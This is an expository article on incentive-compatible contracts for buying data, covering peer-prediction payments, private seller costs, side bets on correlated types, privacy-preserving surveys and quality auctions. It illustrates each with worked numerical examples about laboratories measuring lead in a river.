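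The fitting method must meet two conditions. First, its expected squared error must depend only on the points and the sellers' variances, not on the unknown function. Ordinary linear regression and polynomial fitting both satisfy this. Second, the buyer must be able to fit the curve with any one report missing. Fitting a straight line takes two readings, so the buyer needs at least three sellers. If the buyer and the sellers will eventually observe the true value at some point, the buyer can add it to the data as a report with no error, and the second condition is no longer necessary.

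The choice of sampling points affects the size of the payments, and a choice that makes sense statistically can still expose some sellers to a lot of risk. Suppose the three laboratories sample the river at points one kilometre apart, the buyer assumes that the concentration follows a straight line, and the target is still two runs each. The slope d is 4 for all of them, because it depends only on a laboratory's own target. For the middle laboratory, f is the average of its neighbours' readings and c is 5, as before. For a laboratory at the end, the buyer has to extend the line beyond the other two points, which means doubling the middle reading and subtracting the far one. This prediction has variance 4/2 + 1/2 = 5/2, so the squared gap averages 3 and c must be 14. The laboratory receives 1,400 dollars minus 400 times the squared gap. It still expects 200 dollars, but with normal errors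 the standard deviation of its payment is now about 1,700 dollars.

The buyer has to choose the sellers, their points and their target efforts together, and finding the best plan can be hard. A special case is C-optimal design, in which statisticians look for the points that estimate one chosen quantity most precisely. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Cai and colleagues offer two ways around this.

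The first is to settle for a good plan instead of the best one. The formulas for c and d work for any targets, so a buyer who finds a plan that costs at most 10% more than the best can write a contract that also costs at most 10% more. By contrast, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a general method for making honesty a dominant strategy, can fail when the designer can only approximate the best outcome.

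The second applies when the points are fixed in advance and the buyer only has to decide which seller measures each one. For linear regression and similar methods, the error of the fitted curve is a weighted sum of the sellers' variances, and the weights depend on the points but not on who measures them. The buyer can therefore find, for each possible pair of seller and point, the effort that gives the lowest combined cost of error and payment. The buyer then matches sellers to points to minimize the total of these costs, which fast algorithms can do.

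Ridge regression is a common method that breaks the first condition. It pulls the fitted coefficients toward zero, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. The size of the bias depends on the function the buyer is trying to learn, so the buyer can't calculate a plan's total error. Sellers can't calculate their expected payments either, so they don't know whether to sign.

Both problems can be solved if the points are fixed in advance. The bias then doesn't depend on who measures each point or how carefully, so the buyer can ignore it and plan using the variance alone. To correct the payments, the buyer makes a second, unbiased estimate from the same reports by the other sellers, and adds a term based on the squared difference between the two estimates. On average, this term offsets the amount by which the bias lowers the payment. It doesn't affect the seller's incentive to work, because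 it doesn't depend on the seller's own report.

### Would sellers report what they measured?

Cai and colleagues' sellers can't choose what number to report. A real laboratory can, so the contract needs a separate test for honesty.

It passes in the important case where a laboratory has no idea of the concentration before it measures and the other two are honest. The laboratory's best guess of the others' average is then its own reading. If it adds s to that reading, it loses 400s² dollars on average, so it does best to report the number it got.

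Most laboratories will have some prior knowledge, though. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) studies two players who are paid according to how closely their answers agree. When the payment falls with the squared distance between the answers, a player's best answer is the expected value of the other player's answer. For a laboratory with prior knowledge, this is the posterior mean, which lies between what it expected and what it measured.

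Suppose all three laboratories know that last year's concentration was 10 and that the change since then has mean zero and variance 1/2. Last year's figure is then as informative as two test runs. A laboratory that does its two runs and reads 12 should estimate the true value at about 11, halfway between the two figures, and expect the others to report about 11 as well. Reporting 11 instead of 12 raises its expected payment by 400 dollars. Averaged over all possible readings, moving its report halfway toward last year's figure earns it an extra 100 dollars.

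The damage to effort is worse. If the laboratory does no runs and reports 10, the squared gap between its report and the honest average of the others is on average 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, the same as after two honest runs. The laboratory therefore expects the same 200 dollars and keeps all of it because it spent nothing on runs. Even one run isn't worthwhile, since it would cost 100 dollars and reduce the expected deduction by only 67. In effect the contract buys a level of precision that a seller can supply from what it already knows.

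The others can reason in the same way. If a laboratory does its two runs but expects the other two to shade their reports halfway towards 10, it should report 10.5 after a reading of 12. If it expects them to do that, it should report 10.25, and so on towards 10. Waggoner and Chen prove that for two players this reasoning always converges on the average implied by what both of them know, and know that the other knows, which here is last year's figure. Few laboratory managers would reason that far, but the first step is easy to see and already profitable. If all three reason their way to 10, or agree to report it without testing anything, every gap is zero and the buyer pays 1,500 dollars for a number it could have looked up.

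A buyer who knows the laboratories' prior can restore the incentive to report truthfully by shading the readings itself, much as the buyer in Miller and colleagues' method works out the forecast from the seller's report. The buyer moves each raw reading halfway to 10 and compares the result with the average of the others' raw readings. Each laboratory then does best to report its true reading if the others do. To make two runs worthwhile for laboratories that already have last year's figure, the buyer has to raise d to 16 and c to 10. The expected payment is still 200 dollars, but the buyer now needs to know the sellers' prior as well as their variance functions.

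Some such knowledge is unavoidable. Waggoner and Chen prove that without verification, no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every possible pattern of private information. They consider one player who knows more than all the others. The others behave the same way whichever of two facts this expert has learned, so the report that pays the expert best in one case pays just as well in the other. For instance, if only one laboratory knows about a chemical spill upstream, comparing its report with those of its peers gives it no strict reason to reveal the spill.

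The contract also doesn't penalize a distortion that all the sellers share. If every laboratory subtracts two units, perhaps because a factory owner would like a lower figure, the gaps between their reports don't change. The laboratories receive the same payments as for honest reports, and the buyer's estimate is two units too low. No choice of c and d can fix this, because the payment depends only on differences between reports.

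### When other buyers want the same data

The result that hidden effort costs the buyer nothing also depends on having only one buyer. A laboratory that measures the river can sell the same reading to the water company, the city and an environmental group at almost no extra cost. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings*, studied the case where each buyer offers a contract of Cai and colleagues' form.

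The seller's effort depends on the sum of the slopes d in all the buyers' offers, and every buyer receives the same quality regardless of how much it contributed. Together, the constants c only have to cover the cost of the effort. Each buyer would therefore like the others to provide most of the money.

Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, extended the analysis to a broad class of variance functions. They assume that buyers choose their contracts at the same time, that each buyer knows how the others will analyse the data, and that sellers cannot alter what they measured. If effort has no upper limit, the market has either no equilibrium or infinitely many, which all involve the same effort and differ only in who pays for it. In the extreme case, one buyer covers the whole cost and the others pay nothing on average.

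Suppose two buyers want data from the three laboratories. Each values accuracy as the single buyer did, and neither minds if the other also gets a good estimate. The outcome is best for everyone together when each laboratory does √8, or about 2.8, runs, but in the equilibrium from Westenbroek and colleagues' formula, each does four. Each buyer sets d at 8, and the two constants c for each laboratory must add up to 10, with neither below 3. At one end of this range, the first buyer pays nothing on average and the second pays 400 dollars per laboratory. At the other end, these payments are reversed, and every split in between is also an equilibrium.

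Free-riding leads to too much effort instead of too little. When one buyer gets a laboratory to work harder, the laboratory's gaps shrink, so the other buyer's contract automatically pays it more. This offsets the other buyer's benefit, and the outcome would be efficient if nothing else happened. But a more accurate laboratory also improves the estimate f for its two peers. Their gaps shrink too, so the other buyer has to pay them more and the first buyer can cut its own payments to them. Each buyer therefore has a reason to push effort beyond what is worthwhile, partly at the other's expense. Westenbroek and colleagues (2017) prove, for one particular variance function, that equilibrium effort is always above the social optimum when reports are linked in this way.

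In this example, the total cost, counting the runs and the value that both buyers place on accuracy, is only about 6% higher than it could be. With a third buyer, there is no equilibrium. In equilibrium, each buyer's slope d must equal 4, the slope it would choose alone, plus an amount that depends on the other buyers' slopes. With two buyers this amount is d/2, so d = 4 + d/2 and d is 8. With three buyers the amount is d, and no number satisfies d = 4 + d. Each buyer always wants to offer a steeper contract than the others do. For buyers who take plain averages and value the data equally, the same formula implies that an equilibrium exists only if there are fewer buyers than sellers.

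A limit on how much effort sellers can make prevents this escalation. Westenbroek and colleagues proved in 2019 that equilibria always exist under such a limit, though there are infinitely many and the level of effort may differ between them. They also proved that without a limit, an equilibrium is efficient only if no seller's accuracy affects the benchmark for any other seller. Buyers who use linear regression never meet this condition, and probably few other buyers can, because the contract relies on comparing sellers with one another.

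In an example from the 2017 paper, two buyers fit a straight line to reports from two sellers. The market is efficient when the sellers measure at opposite ends of the range, but as the two points move together, the ratio of the total cost to the lowest possible cost grows without bound. The example is less telling than it looks because it violates Cai and colleagues' condition. Removing one of the two reports leaves a single point, which does not determine a line.

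Wadhwa and Dong (2020), in *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets*, tried to predict which of the many equilibria buyers would settle on by using two standard refinements, which are stricter definitions of equilibrium. Neither singles out one equilibrium. The same problem arises beyond squared gaps, in any contract of their type that adds a fixed sum to a payment that depends on effort. The fixed sums affect only whether the seller signs, which depends only on their total, so nothing in the model determines how buyers divide that total. Wadhwa and Dong conclude that a cleverer payment formula is unlikely to solve the problem.

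Changing who buys from whom may work better. Westenbroek and colleagues find that the multiplicity disappears if each seller deals with only one buyer, but returns if even one seller is shared. Exclusive contracts are wasteful, however, when a second buyer could use the same reading for free. If the two buyers in the example instead formed a consortium, they would act as a single buyer with d = 8 and get the efficient 2.8 runs, but they would have to negotiate how to split the bill, a question the market also left open.

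## Contracts when each seller's skill is private

The contract that pays 500 dollars minus 400 times the squared gap buys two runs at cost, but only if the buyer is right about how accurate each run is. Suppose one of the three laboratories has better equipment than the buyer thinks, so that e runs give it an error variance of 1/(2e) instead of 1/e. If the other two do two runs each, its expected profit in hundreds of dollars is

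5 − 4[1/(2e) + 1/4] − e = 4 − 2/e − e.

This is highest at e = √2, or about 1.41 runs, if we allow fractions of a run. The laboratory does less work than the buyer wanted but delivers a more accurate reading than the buyer expected, and it keeps about 117 dollars above its costs. Economists call this surplus an **information rent**. A buyer who knew about the equipment could lower the fixed sum by 117 dollars and get the same work.

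Suppose another laboratory has worn-out equipment and a variance of 2/e. Its best choice is about 2.83 runs, and even then it expects to lose 166 dollars, so it refuses the contract. If only two laboratories sign, each has one peer instead of two, so the benchmark's variance rises from 1/4 to 1/2. An ordinary laboratory that expected to break even now expects to lose 100 dollars, and it will refuse too unless the buyer raises the fixed sum.

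The buyer could keep the weak laboratory by paying everyone 166 dollars more, but then the ordinary laboratory would earn a rent of 166 dollars and the best one 283. With a single contract, the buyer must either lose some sellers or overpay the others.

### Offering a menu

A seller's **cost type**, written θ, is its cost per unit of precision, where precision is one divided by the variance. A run at an ordinary laboratory adds one unit of precision and costs 100 dollars, so its cost type is 100. The best laboratory's cost type is 50 and the weakest's is 200. The buyer can write a different contract for each cost type and let sellers choose, as long as each seller prefers the contract meant for its own type.

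A good menu reduces the rent but doesn't remove it. Suppose the buyer deals with one laboratory, whose cost is equally likely to be 50 or 100 dollars per unit, and values accuracy as before, at 3,600 dollars per unit of variance. If the buyer knew the cost, it would buy six units from a 100-dollar laboratory and about 8.5 from a 50-dollar one. But a 50-dollar laboratory could pretend to be a 100-dollar one, collect 600 dollars, and produce the six units for 300. To prevent this, the buyer has to offer the 50-dollar laboratory a contract that gives it a profit of 300 dollars.

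In general, the rent is the difference in cost multiplied by the amount the buyer would purchase from the more expensive type. *Contracting for Information* (Wang, 2026) derives this formula for one researcher with private costs. Because the rent grows with that amount, the buyer has a reason to purchase less from the expensive type. In the example, each unit in the 100-dollar laboratory's contract adds 50 dollars to the rent of an equally likely 50-dollar laboratory. The buyer should therefore act as if the unit cost 150 dollars and ask for 4.9 units instead of six. This lowers the rent to 245 dollars but makes the reading less accurate whenever the laboratory is expensive. Wang proves that, when the researcher makes no hidden investment, the efficient type supplies exactly as much information as a fully informed buyer would want from it. The inefficient type never supplies more than such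 a buyer would want from it.

Wang's buyer can see which experiment the researcher ran and pay for it directly, so effort is not hidden once the work starts. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) builds, step by step, a menu that can cover more than two types, and proves that this menu only needs to stop each type from imitating its nearest neighbours.

### COPE and the virtual cost

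Luo and colleagues handle private costs and hidden effort together with a mechanism called COPE (COst and Prediction Elicitation). Sellers can have any cost type within a known range. After they state their types, the buyer gives each seller a target effort and the constants that complete that seller's payment formula.

To choose the targets, the buyer has to know how much rent each one creates. Let q(θ) be the target precision for type θ, and U(θ) the expected profit of an honest seller of that type. A seller who overstates its cost by a small amount h can earn what the higher type earns, plus h on every unit, because its units really cost h less. Honesty therefore requires

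U(θ) ≥ U(θ + h) + h·q(θ + h).

The higher type must not want to understate its cost either, which gives U(θ + h) ≥ U(θ) − h·q(θ). As h shrinks, the two conditions leave only one possibility: profit falls at the rate q(θ) as cost rises. The buyer can hold the most expensive type, θ_high, to zero profit, so every other type earns

U(θ) = ∫ q(z) dz, taken from θ to θ_high.

A unit of precision in type z's target thus raises the rent of every type cheaper than z. If F(z) is the share of sellers with costs below z and f(z) is the density of sellers at z, the average rent is the average of q(θ)F(θ)/f(θ). Adding the cost of the work, the buyer's average payment is the average of

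[θ + F(θ)/f(θ)]·q(θ).

The expression in brackets is the **virtual cost**, the buyer's cost per unit of precision, including the rent. If costs are spread evenly over a range that starts at θ_low, the virtual cost is 2θ − θ_low. With a range of 50 to 200 dollars, the three laboratories have virtual costs of 50, 150 and 350 dollars. The buyer sets the targets as if these were the real costs.

### What COPE pays

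The payment to a seller is

π + K[B − (x − ŷ)²],

where x is the true value, ŷ is the seller's report, and B is the squared error that an honest seller should expect at the target effort. The constant K makes the target the seller's best choice of effort, much as d did in Cai and colleagues' contract. The bracket averages zero when the seller does as asked, so π is the expected payment. It covers the cost of the work and the rent.

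Suppose the three laboratories state their true costs, and last year's lead concentration of 10 is as informative as two runs. With costs proportional to precision, a unit is worth the same to the buyer whoever supplies it, so the buyer hires only the 50-dollar laboratory. Its target is about 6.5 units, which cost it 324 dollars. It expects to receive 535 dollars, including a rent of 211. The rent would be 398 dollars if this laboratory were the only candidate. Competition lowers it because the laboratory would lose the job if it claimed a cost above 100 dollars, so the integral that determines the rent stops at 100.

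Overstating its cost doesn't help the seller. If it claims 90 dollars, it still gets the job, but with a target of only 3.3 units and a smaller K. It then does best by completing about 5.1 units, more than the buyer asked for, and its expected profit falls from 211 to 192 dollars.

The laboratory also reports its best estimate rather than its raw reading, as COPE is designed to ensure. After a reading of 12, it reports about 11.5, because it takes last year's figure into account. The buyer knows last year's figure and the target effort, so it can reverse the adjustment and recover the 12. COPE's calculation of K accounts for this prior knowledge, so sellers who already know something still find it worthwhile to do the work.

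The buyer hires several sellers when each extra unit of precision costs a seller more than the last. Luo and colleagues study a quadratic cost of θq²/2, where θ now measures how steeply a seller's costs rise. With this cost, the first bit of work costs any seller almost nothing. The table applies their formula to the three laboratories.

| Cost type θ | Virtual cost type | Target if the buyer knew the types | Target under COPE |
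|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.16 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Because the types are private, the buyer gives more of the work to the best laboratory and less to the other two. Total precision is lower than if the types were known.

Luo and colleagues simulated markets with 3 to 19 sellers and compared COPE with an ideal in which the buyer and the sellers know everything and act as one. COPE's joint profit, the value of the prediction minus the cost of the work, came within 10% of the ideal with linear costs and within 3% with quadratic costs. Rents move money from the buyer to the sellers without changing this total, so these figures don't measure how much of the profit the buyer keeps.

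COPE improved the buyer's own result by at least 10% with linear costs and 5% with quadratic costs, compared with a single contract that treats all sellers as equally able. The single contract's joint profit came close to COPE's when there were fewer than four sellers with linear costs or fewer than six with quadratic costs, but its performance depended on which cost the buyer assumed. A buyer with only three laboratories may therefore gain little from a menu if it can guess their typical cost.

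### Putting peers in place of the truth

COPE pays sellers after the true value, x, is known. Luo and colleagues leave unverifiable cases, such as the quality of a book, to future work. The buyer of lead measurements cannot verify x either, but could try to use another laboratory's reading in its place.

If the peer is honest and its error is independent with variance W, the squared gap exceeds the squared error by W on average. The buyer can offset this by adding KW to the payment. Each combination of claimed cost, effort and report then has the same expected payment as before, so COPE's argument for honesty still works, provided that the peer is honest.

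With linear costs, however, COPE hires only one laboratory, which leaves no peer to compare it with. The buyer must therefore also hire the 100-dollar laboratory, whose units of precision cost twice as much. Buying less precision from this peer saves money but makes the best laboratory's payment more variable. With normal errors, the standard deviation of that payment is about 600 dollars when the benchmark is the truth, about 3,150 dollars when it is a peer's reading with two units of precision, and about 10,800 dollars when the peer has half a unit. The expected payment is 535 dollars in all three cases. A risk-neutral seller wouldn't mind the variation, but a real laboratory probably wouldn't sign such a contract.

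The guarantee is also weaker when a peer's report is the standard, because a seller's best effort and best report then depend on what the other sellers do. Under COPE they don't, because the standard is the truth. Suppose the peer has a target of two units but does no work and submits last year's figure of 10. The best laboratory would then do best to submit 10 as well. It would collect about 2,760 dollars for doing nothing, most of it money that the buyer added to compensate for the peer's noise.

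A peer that works less than its target also lowers the other laboratory's expected payment, so each laboratory has to trust the others before it signs. One alternative is to test quality claims against the delivered data, as Hu and colleagues do in their auction.

### Side bets on what other sellers claim

COPE leaves sellers a rent partly because Luo and colleagues assume that cost types are independent, so a laboratory can't infer anything about anyone else's costs from its own. If costs are correlated, the buyer may be able to extract the whole rent.

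This idea comes from auctions. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Crémer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which an auctioneer can capture all of the bidders' surplus. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) characterises the cases in which the auctioneer earns as much as if it knew what every bidder would pay. The auctioneer uses lotteries whose outcomes depend on what the other bidders say.

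For a data buyer, the lottery would work as a side bet. In the earlier example, a single laboratory had a cost of either 50 or 100 dollars per unit. Now a second laboratory works for the same buyer on another lake. Both recruit from the same pool of technicians, so their costs match 60% of the time. The buyer adds a bet to the contract for 100-dollar laboratories. A laboratory that takes this contract wins 600 dollars if the other laboratory also claims a cost of 100 dollars, and loses 900 dollars if the other claims 50.

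A true 100-dollar laboratory expects to break even on this bet, since 0.6 × 600 − 0.4 × 900 = 0. A 50-dollar laboratory that pretends to be a 100-dollar one expects 0.4 × 600 − 0.6 × 900 = −300 dollars, because the other laboratory is probably also a 50-dollar one. This loss cancels the 300 dollars it would gain by pretending. The buyer no longer has to pay a rent, so it has no reason to distort the amounts it buys. It buys six units from a 100-dollar laboratory and 8.5 from a 50-dollar one, and on average pays only the laboratories' costs.

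According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), even an arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough to remove all or nearly all of the rent. The usual condition is convex independence: no type's beliefs about the others are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. With two types, the beliefs only have to differ. But suppose there is also a 75-dollar laboratory, which believes there is a 50% chance that the other laboratory will claim 100 dollars. If a bet on that claim breaks even for the 75-dollar laboratory, at least one of the other two types must break even or gain from it. The buyer may then need a more detailed bet, perhaps on the claims of several peers.

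*Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012) applies the method to trade in information, but there the customers have the private types. A single contract can be enough, because customers with different beliefs expect it to cost them different amounts. Kong and colleagues treat peer prediction as one mechanism in the older tradition of side payments based on correlation, though Miller and colleagues aim to get honest data, while Crémer and McLean aim to leave the informed party with no surplus.

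### Why buyers don't use these bets

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls the result a puzzle because it suggests that private information is often worthless to the people who have it. Real sellers seem to profit from what they know, so some of the result's assumptions must usually fail.

The size of the bets is an obvious problem. In the example, an honest 100-dollar laboratory loses 900 dollars 40% of the time, on a job that pays 600. If the two laboratories had the same type 51% of the time instead of 60%, the buyer would need a bet in which a laboratory wins 7,350 dollars or loses 7,650. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a proof by Robert that full extraction fails if the parties have limited liability or dislike risk. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) similarly finds that full extraction is possible when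 parties only need to break even on average to participate, but is impossible in general when nobody may lose money after the fact.

The buyer also needs to know the sellers' beliefs very precisely, because an error of one percentage point can break the contract. Suppose the buyer designs the bet for a probability of 51%, but the laboratories' costs are actually unrelated, so the true probability is 50%. An honest 100-dollar laboratory then expects to lose 150 dollars and refuses to sign. A 50-dollar laboratory that pretends to be a 100-dollar one expects to lose the same 150 dollars on the bet but gains 300 from pretending, so it lies. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists the need for such precise knowledge among the standard criticisms, together with the assumptions that the agents know the same distribution exactly and are risk-neutral. *Uncertainty and Robustness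 of Surplus Extraction* confirms that extraction fails once the uncertainty about beliefs is large enough.

Finally, the bets can only separate sellers with different beliefs. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, focus on whether a party's beliefs about others determine its own preferences. If two laboratories have different costs but the same beliefs about their competitors, any bet is worth the same to both, and the lower-cost one keeps its rent. This seems likely to be common, since a laboratory may have low costs because it bought a machine at a good price, which would not change its beliefs about its competitors.

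### Joining menus to peer scores

A buyer could use a proper scoring rule instead of a custom-made bet. Each claimed cost implies a forecast of the other sellers' claims, and the buyer pays the seller more when that forecast proves accurate. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) adds such scores to a general model in which agents have private types and take hidden actions.

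With the quadratic rule, Tian shows that the buyer must multiply the score by at least the gain from lying divided by the squared distance between the honest and the false forecast. For the laboratories with a 60% chance of matching, the forecasts are (60%, 40%) and (40%, 60%), and the squared distance is 0.08, so the smallest multiplier is 300/0.08 = 3,750 dollars. If the chance of matching is 51%, it is 375,000 dollars. The payment varies by less than the multiplier because similar forecasts get similar scores. The gap between the best and the worst outcome is 1,500 dollars in the first case and 15,000 in the second, the same as for the side bets.

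When there are finitely many types, Tian proves that a large enough multiplier exists if a higher type for one seller makes higher types among the others strictly more likely. If cost can take any value, no multiplier is large enough to stop small lies. A laboratory that sells six units and is paid its stated cost gains six dollars for each dollar it adds to the cost per unit. Halving the lie halves the gain but cuts the expected loss on the score to a quarter, so a small enough lie is always profitable. This may matter less in practice, because a larger multiplier makes the profitable lies smaller, and a buyer might tolerate an overstatement of a dollar or two.

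The scores also don't give sellers a reason to do the work. Tian treats effort as a separate condition, so a data buyer would still need something like a squared-gap payment to get the runs done. The scores don't necessarily recover the rent either. *Elicitability* (2025) explains that Crémer and McLean did not use a standard quadratic score because such rules give very little control over how much each type expects to receive. This difficulty doesn't arise in the two-laboratory example, because both types expect the same score from an honest claim and the buyer can subtract it.

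Other recent work mostly studies either private types or peer scoring, but not both. Wang mentions payments based on several researchers' reports as an alternative to paying for the experiment directly, but analyses only one researcher. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies agents who learn enough from their own tasks to evaluate one another. Its contracts motivate effort that the principal can't observe, and give more authority over others to the agents whom the principal can most easily monitor directly. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) includes private skill, but the principal checks it through occasional audits. There still seems to be no full counterpart of COPE for a buyer who never learns the truth.

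### Learning the right price over time

A buyer with a steady stream of work doesn't have to ask sellers about their costs. It can offer them all the same bonus, see how good the work is, and adjust the bonus. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) developed this method for tasks with two possible answers, such as the bird photographs.

In their model, sellers differ in accuracy only when some make an effort and others don't. The cost of effort varies by seller and photograph, and the buyer knows neither the costs nor the accuracies. A seller makes an effort when the cost is below a threshold, and a bigger bonus raises the threshold. Sellers whose costs are well below it keep the difference as a rent, as the best laboratory did under the single contract.

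The buyer has no true labels, but it can work out accuracy from how often sellers agree. If each label is right with probability p, two sellers agree with probability m = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p, and using the fact that sellers do no worse than chance, gives

p = 1/2 + √(2m − 1)/2.

If sellers agree on 68% of the photographs at one bonus, their labels are 80% accurate. If they agree on 58% at a lower bonus, the accuracy is 70%. The buyer tries a range of bonuses, estimates the accuracy at each one, and chooses the one that best balances accuracy and cost.

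Sellers who expect to return might be careless whenever the bonus is low, to convince the buyer that good work requires a high one. Liu and Chen therefore divide the sellers at random into two groups and use the data from each group to set the bonus for the other, so a seller's carelessness doesn't affect their own future bonuses. The payment rule subtracts the agreement that sellers would get by favouring one answer, so reporting the same label for everything earns no bonus.

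Over T rounds, the total loss compared with always offering the best bonus grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/4). To halve the average loss, the buyer needs about 16 times as many rounds. This is practical for a company that buys labels every day, but not for someone who wants one measurement of a lake. The method learns what effort costs but doesn't identify which sellers are skilled. Liu and Chen sketch an extension to sellers with different accuracies, which compares each seller with the average of a large group.

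Liu and Chen's earlier mechanism, published in 2016, combined peer scoring with sellers' reports of their private costs. They later judged that asking sellers for their costs was undesirable in practice. The mechanism also paid for simple agreement, so sellers could earn more by all giving the same answer.

### Sellers whose cost is a loss of privacy

Asking sellers about their costs can reveal private information. Suppose a researcher who wants to know how common HIV is among university professors asks each of them how much money they would want for answering. Professors with HIV would probably want more, so the price they name would reveal something about their status.

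*Buying Private Data without Verification* describes a survey in which the buyer never asks for this price. Each participant has a yes-or-no answer and a private cost coefficient c, and the buyer promises a level of privacy ε. The smaller ε is, the less any one answer can change what other people see. At ε = 0.06, one person's answer can make a visible result at most about 6% more likely. A participant's loss of privacy costs them at most εc.

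The survey works as follows:

1. Each person answers or declines, and the buyer counts a refusal as "no".
2. The buyer adds random noise to the number of "yes" answers.
3. The buyer converts each participant's answer into a forecast of the share of "yes" answers among the others.
4. The buyer pays each participant by comparing this forecast with the noisy share, using a quadratic scoring rule.

Standard peer prediction would compare each participant's answer with one peer's, so the payment would reveal the peer's answer. Using the noisy share instead hides that answer. Each participant's payment must also stay confidential, because it depends on their answer.

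The buyer scales the payments so that an honest answer earns at least ετ on average and a lie earns zero or less, where τ is a cost coefficient that most of the population doesn't exceed. In equilibrium, everyone with a coefficient up to τ takes part and answers honestly. The others may do anything, but there are too few of them to distort the result much. The buyer has to know a rough bound on costs and how answers are distributed.

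This simple contract leaves rents to low-cost sellers, because someone with a cost coefficient close to zero gets the same payment as someone with a coefficient close to τ. Side bets couldn't recover these rents, because the model assumes that a person's cost gives no information about other people beyond what the person's answer already gives. Two people with the same answer but different costs would therefore expect the same payoff from any side bet.

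Even so, the rents can be small in a large survey, because the same amount of noise in the count changes the share less when more people are surveyed. Suppose τ is 100 dollars and the buyer wants to be within ten percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence. With 1,000 people, ε can be 0.06, and the buyer must offer each person an expected payment of at least 6 dollars. With 10,000 people, the minimum falls to 60 cents. The minimum total is about 6,000 dollars in both cases.

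Under the stronger assumption that people lose little from an outcome that hardly changes what others believe about them, the required payment depends on ε². The minimum total then falls from about $1,440 with 1,000 people to $144 with 10,000, and approaches zero as the survey grows. These totals exclude the cost of reaching people and the time they spend answering.

The survey also works only if people's own answers affect what they expect others to answer. In the example, a person who answers "yes" must expect the share of "yes" answers among the others to be at least ten percentage points higher than a person who answers "no" expects. If everybody already has a good idea of the true share, their forecasts will be almost the same, and the buyer will have to add less noise or recruit more people to reward honesty.

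## Choosing a seller by claimed quality and testing the delivery

Paying sellers under COPE requires the true value, and a peer's reading is a noisy substitute. A buyer who orders many readings from one seller can also use their scatter as evidence. If the seller delivers fifty readings of the same water, the buyer can measure how much they vary around their average without knowing the true concentration. Hu and colleagues use this scatter in an auction where each seller states a price and a quality, and the buyer orders from one seller and then tests the stated quality against the delivered data.

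Each seller has a fixed cost per sample, c, and a fixed error variance, V, which only the seller knows.

### The auction when quality is known

Suppose first that the buyer knows every seller's variance, perhaps from a public benchmark, but not their costs. If the buyer takes n samples at a price of p each, its loss is

βV/n + pn,

where β is the weight it puts on accuracy. Let β be 10,000, and suppose three sellers offer data.

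| Seller | Cost per sample | Variance | Cost × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

The last column is what one unit of precision costs. The first seller's samples are cheap, but it takes four of them to get as much precision as one sample from the second seller, which costs only 3. The auction uses this comparison:

1. Each seller states a price per sample.
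2. The buyer multiplies each price by the seller's variance to get a score, and picks the seller with the lowest score.
3. The winner's price per sample is the second-lowest score divided by the winner's own variance. If all three state their true costs, the second seller wins and gets 4/1 = 4 per sample.
4. The buyer orders √β·V/√s samples, where V is the winner's variance and s is the second-lowest score. Here that is 100 × 1/2 = 50.

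The quantity rule minimizes the buyer's loss. At a price of p, the loss is lowest when n = √(βV/p), and substituting the price from the third step gives the formula in the fourth. The buyer's loss is 10,000/50 + 4 × 50 = 400. With full information, it would pay the second seller 3 per sample, order about 58, and lose only 346. The 15% gap depends only on how close the runner-up is. If the runner-up's score were 3.1 instead of 4, the gap would be under 2%.

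Stating the true cost is a dominant strategy, because a seller's own price decides only whether it wins. The second seller would still sell 50 samples at 4 each if it stated a price of 3.50. If it stated more than 4, it would lose the order and its profit of 50. The first seller could win by stating 0.70, but it would then have to deliver about 231 samples at 0.75 each, below its cost of 1 per sample.

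### Paying sellers for their contribution

Machine learning researchers often value data by how much it improves a model, which suggests a different way to set prices. Leave-one-out valuation measures how much worse the buyer would do without a given seller. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages what that seller adds to each possible group of other sellers.

Leave-one-out and Shapley payments both work poorly as prices when sellers' costs are private, as Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) show in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*. In their model, the buyer uses the stated costs to decide how much data to take from each seller. In a simulation with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by stating 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

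The reason is easiest to see for leave-one-out, which credits each seller with the difference between the whole result and what the buyer would have had without that seller. If a seller slightly overstates its cost, the buyer takes a little less of its data. The seller loses some payment for that data but saves about the same amount in costs. The buyer also takes more from the other sellers, which improves the result, and leave-one-out credits that improvement to the seller who lied.

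Leave-one-out can also pay so little that no seller would accept. In the auction example, a fully informed buyer would buy 58 samples from the second seller, which cost that seller 173. Without them, the buyer would turn to the first seller, and the error part of the buyer's loss would rise only from 173 to 200. The second seller would therefore receive 27 for data that cost it 173.

The remedy that Fan and colleagues recommend is a payment rule that Roger Myerson published in 1981. If f(u) is the amount the buyer would take from a seller who states a cost of u, a seller who states c receives

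c·f(c) + ∫ f(u) du, taken from c upwards.

The first term covers the stated cost, and the integral is the same kind of information rent as in COPE. A seller who overstates its cost raises the first term but loses at least as much from the integral, so it never gains overall. This requires only that the amount the buyer takes from a seller does not rise with the seller's stated cost.

The auction already pays this way. The buyer takes 50 samples from the second seller at any stated price up to 4 and none above that, so the Myerson payment is 3 × 50 plus (4 − 3) × 50, or 200, which is what the auction pays.

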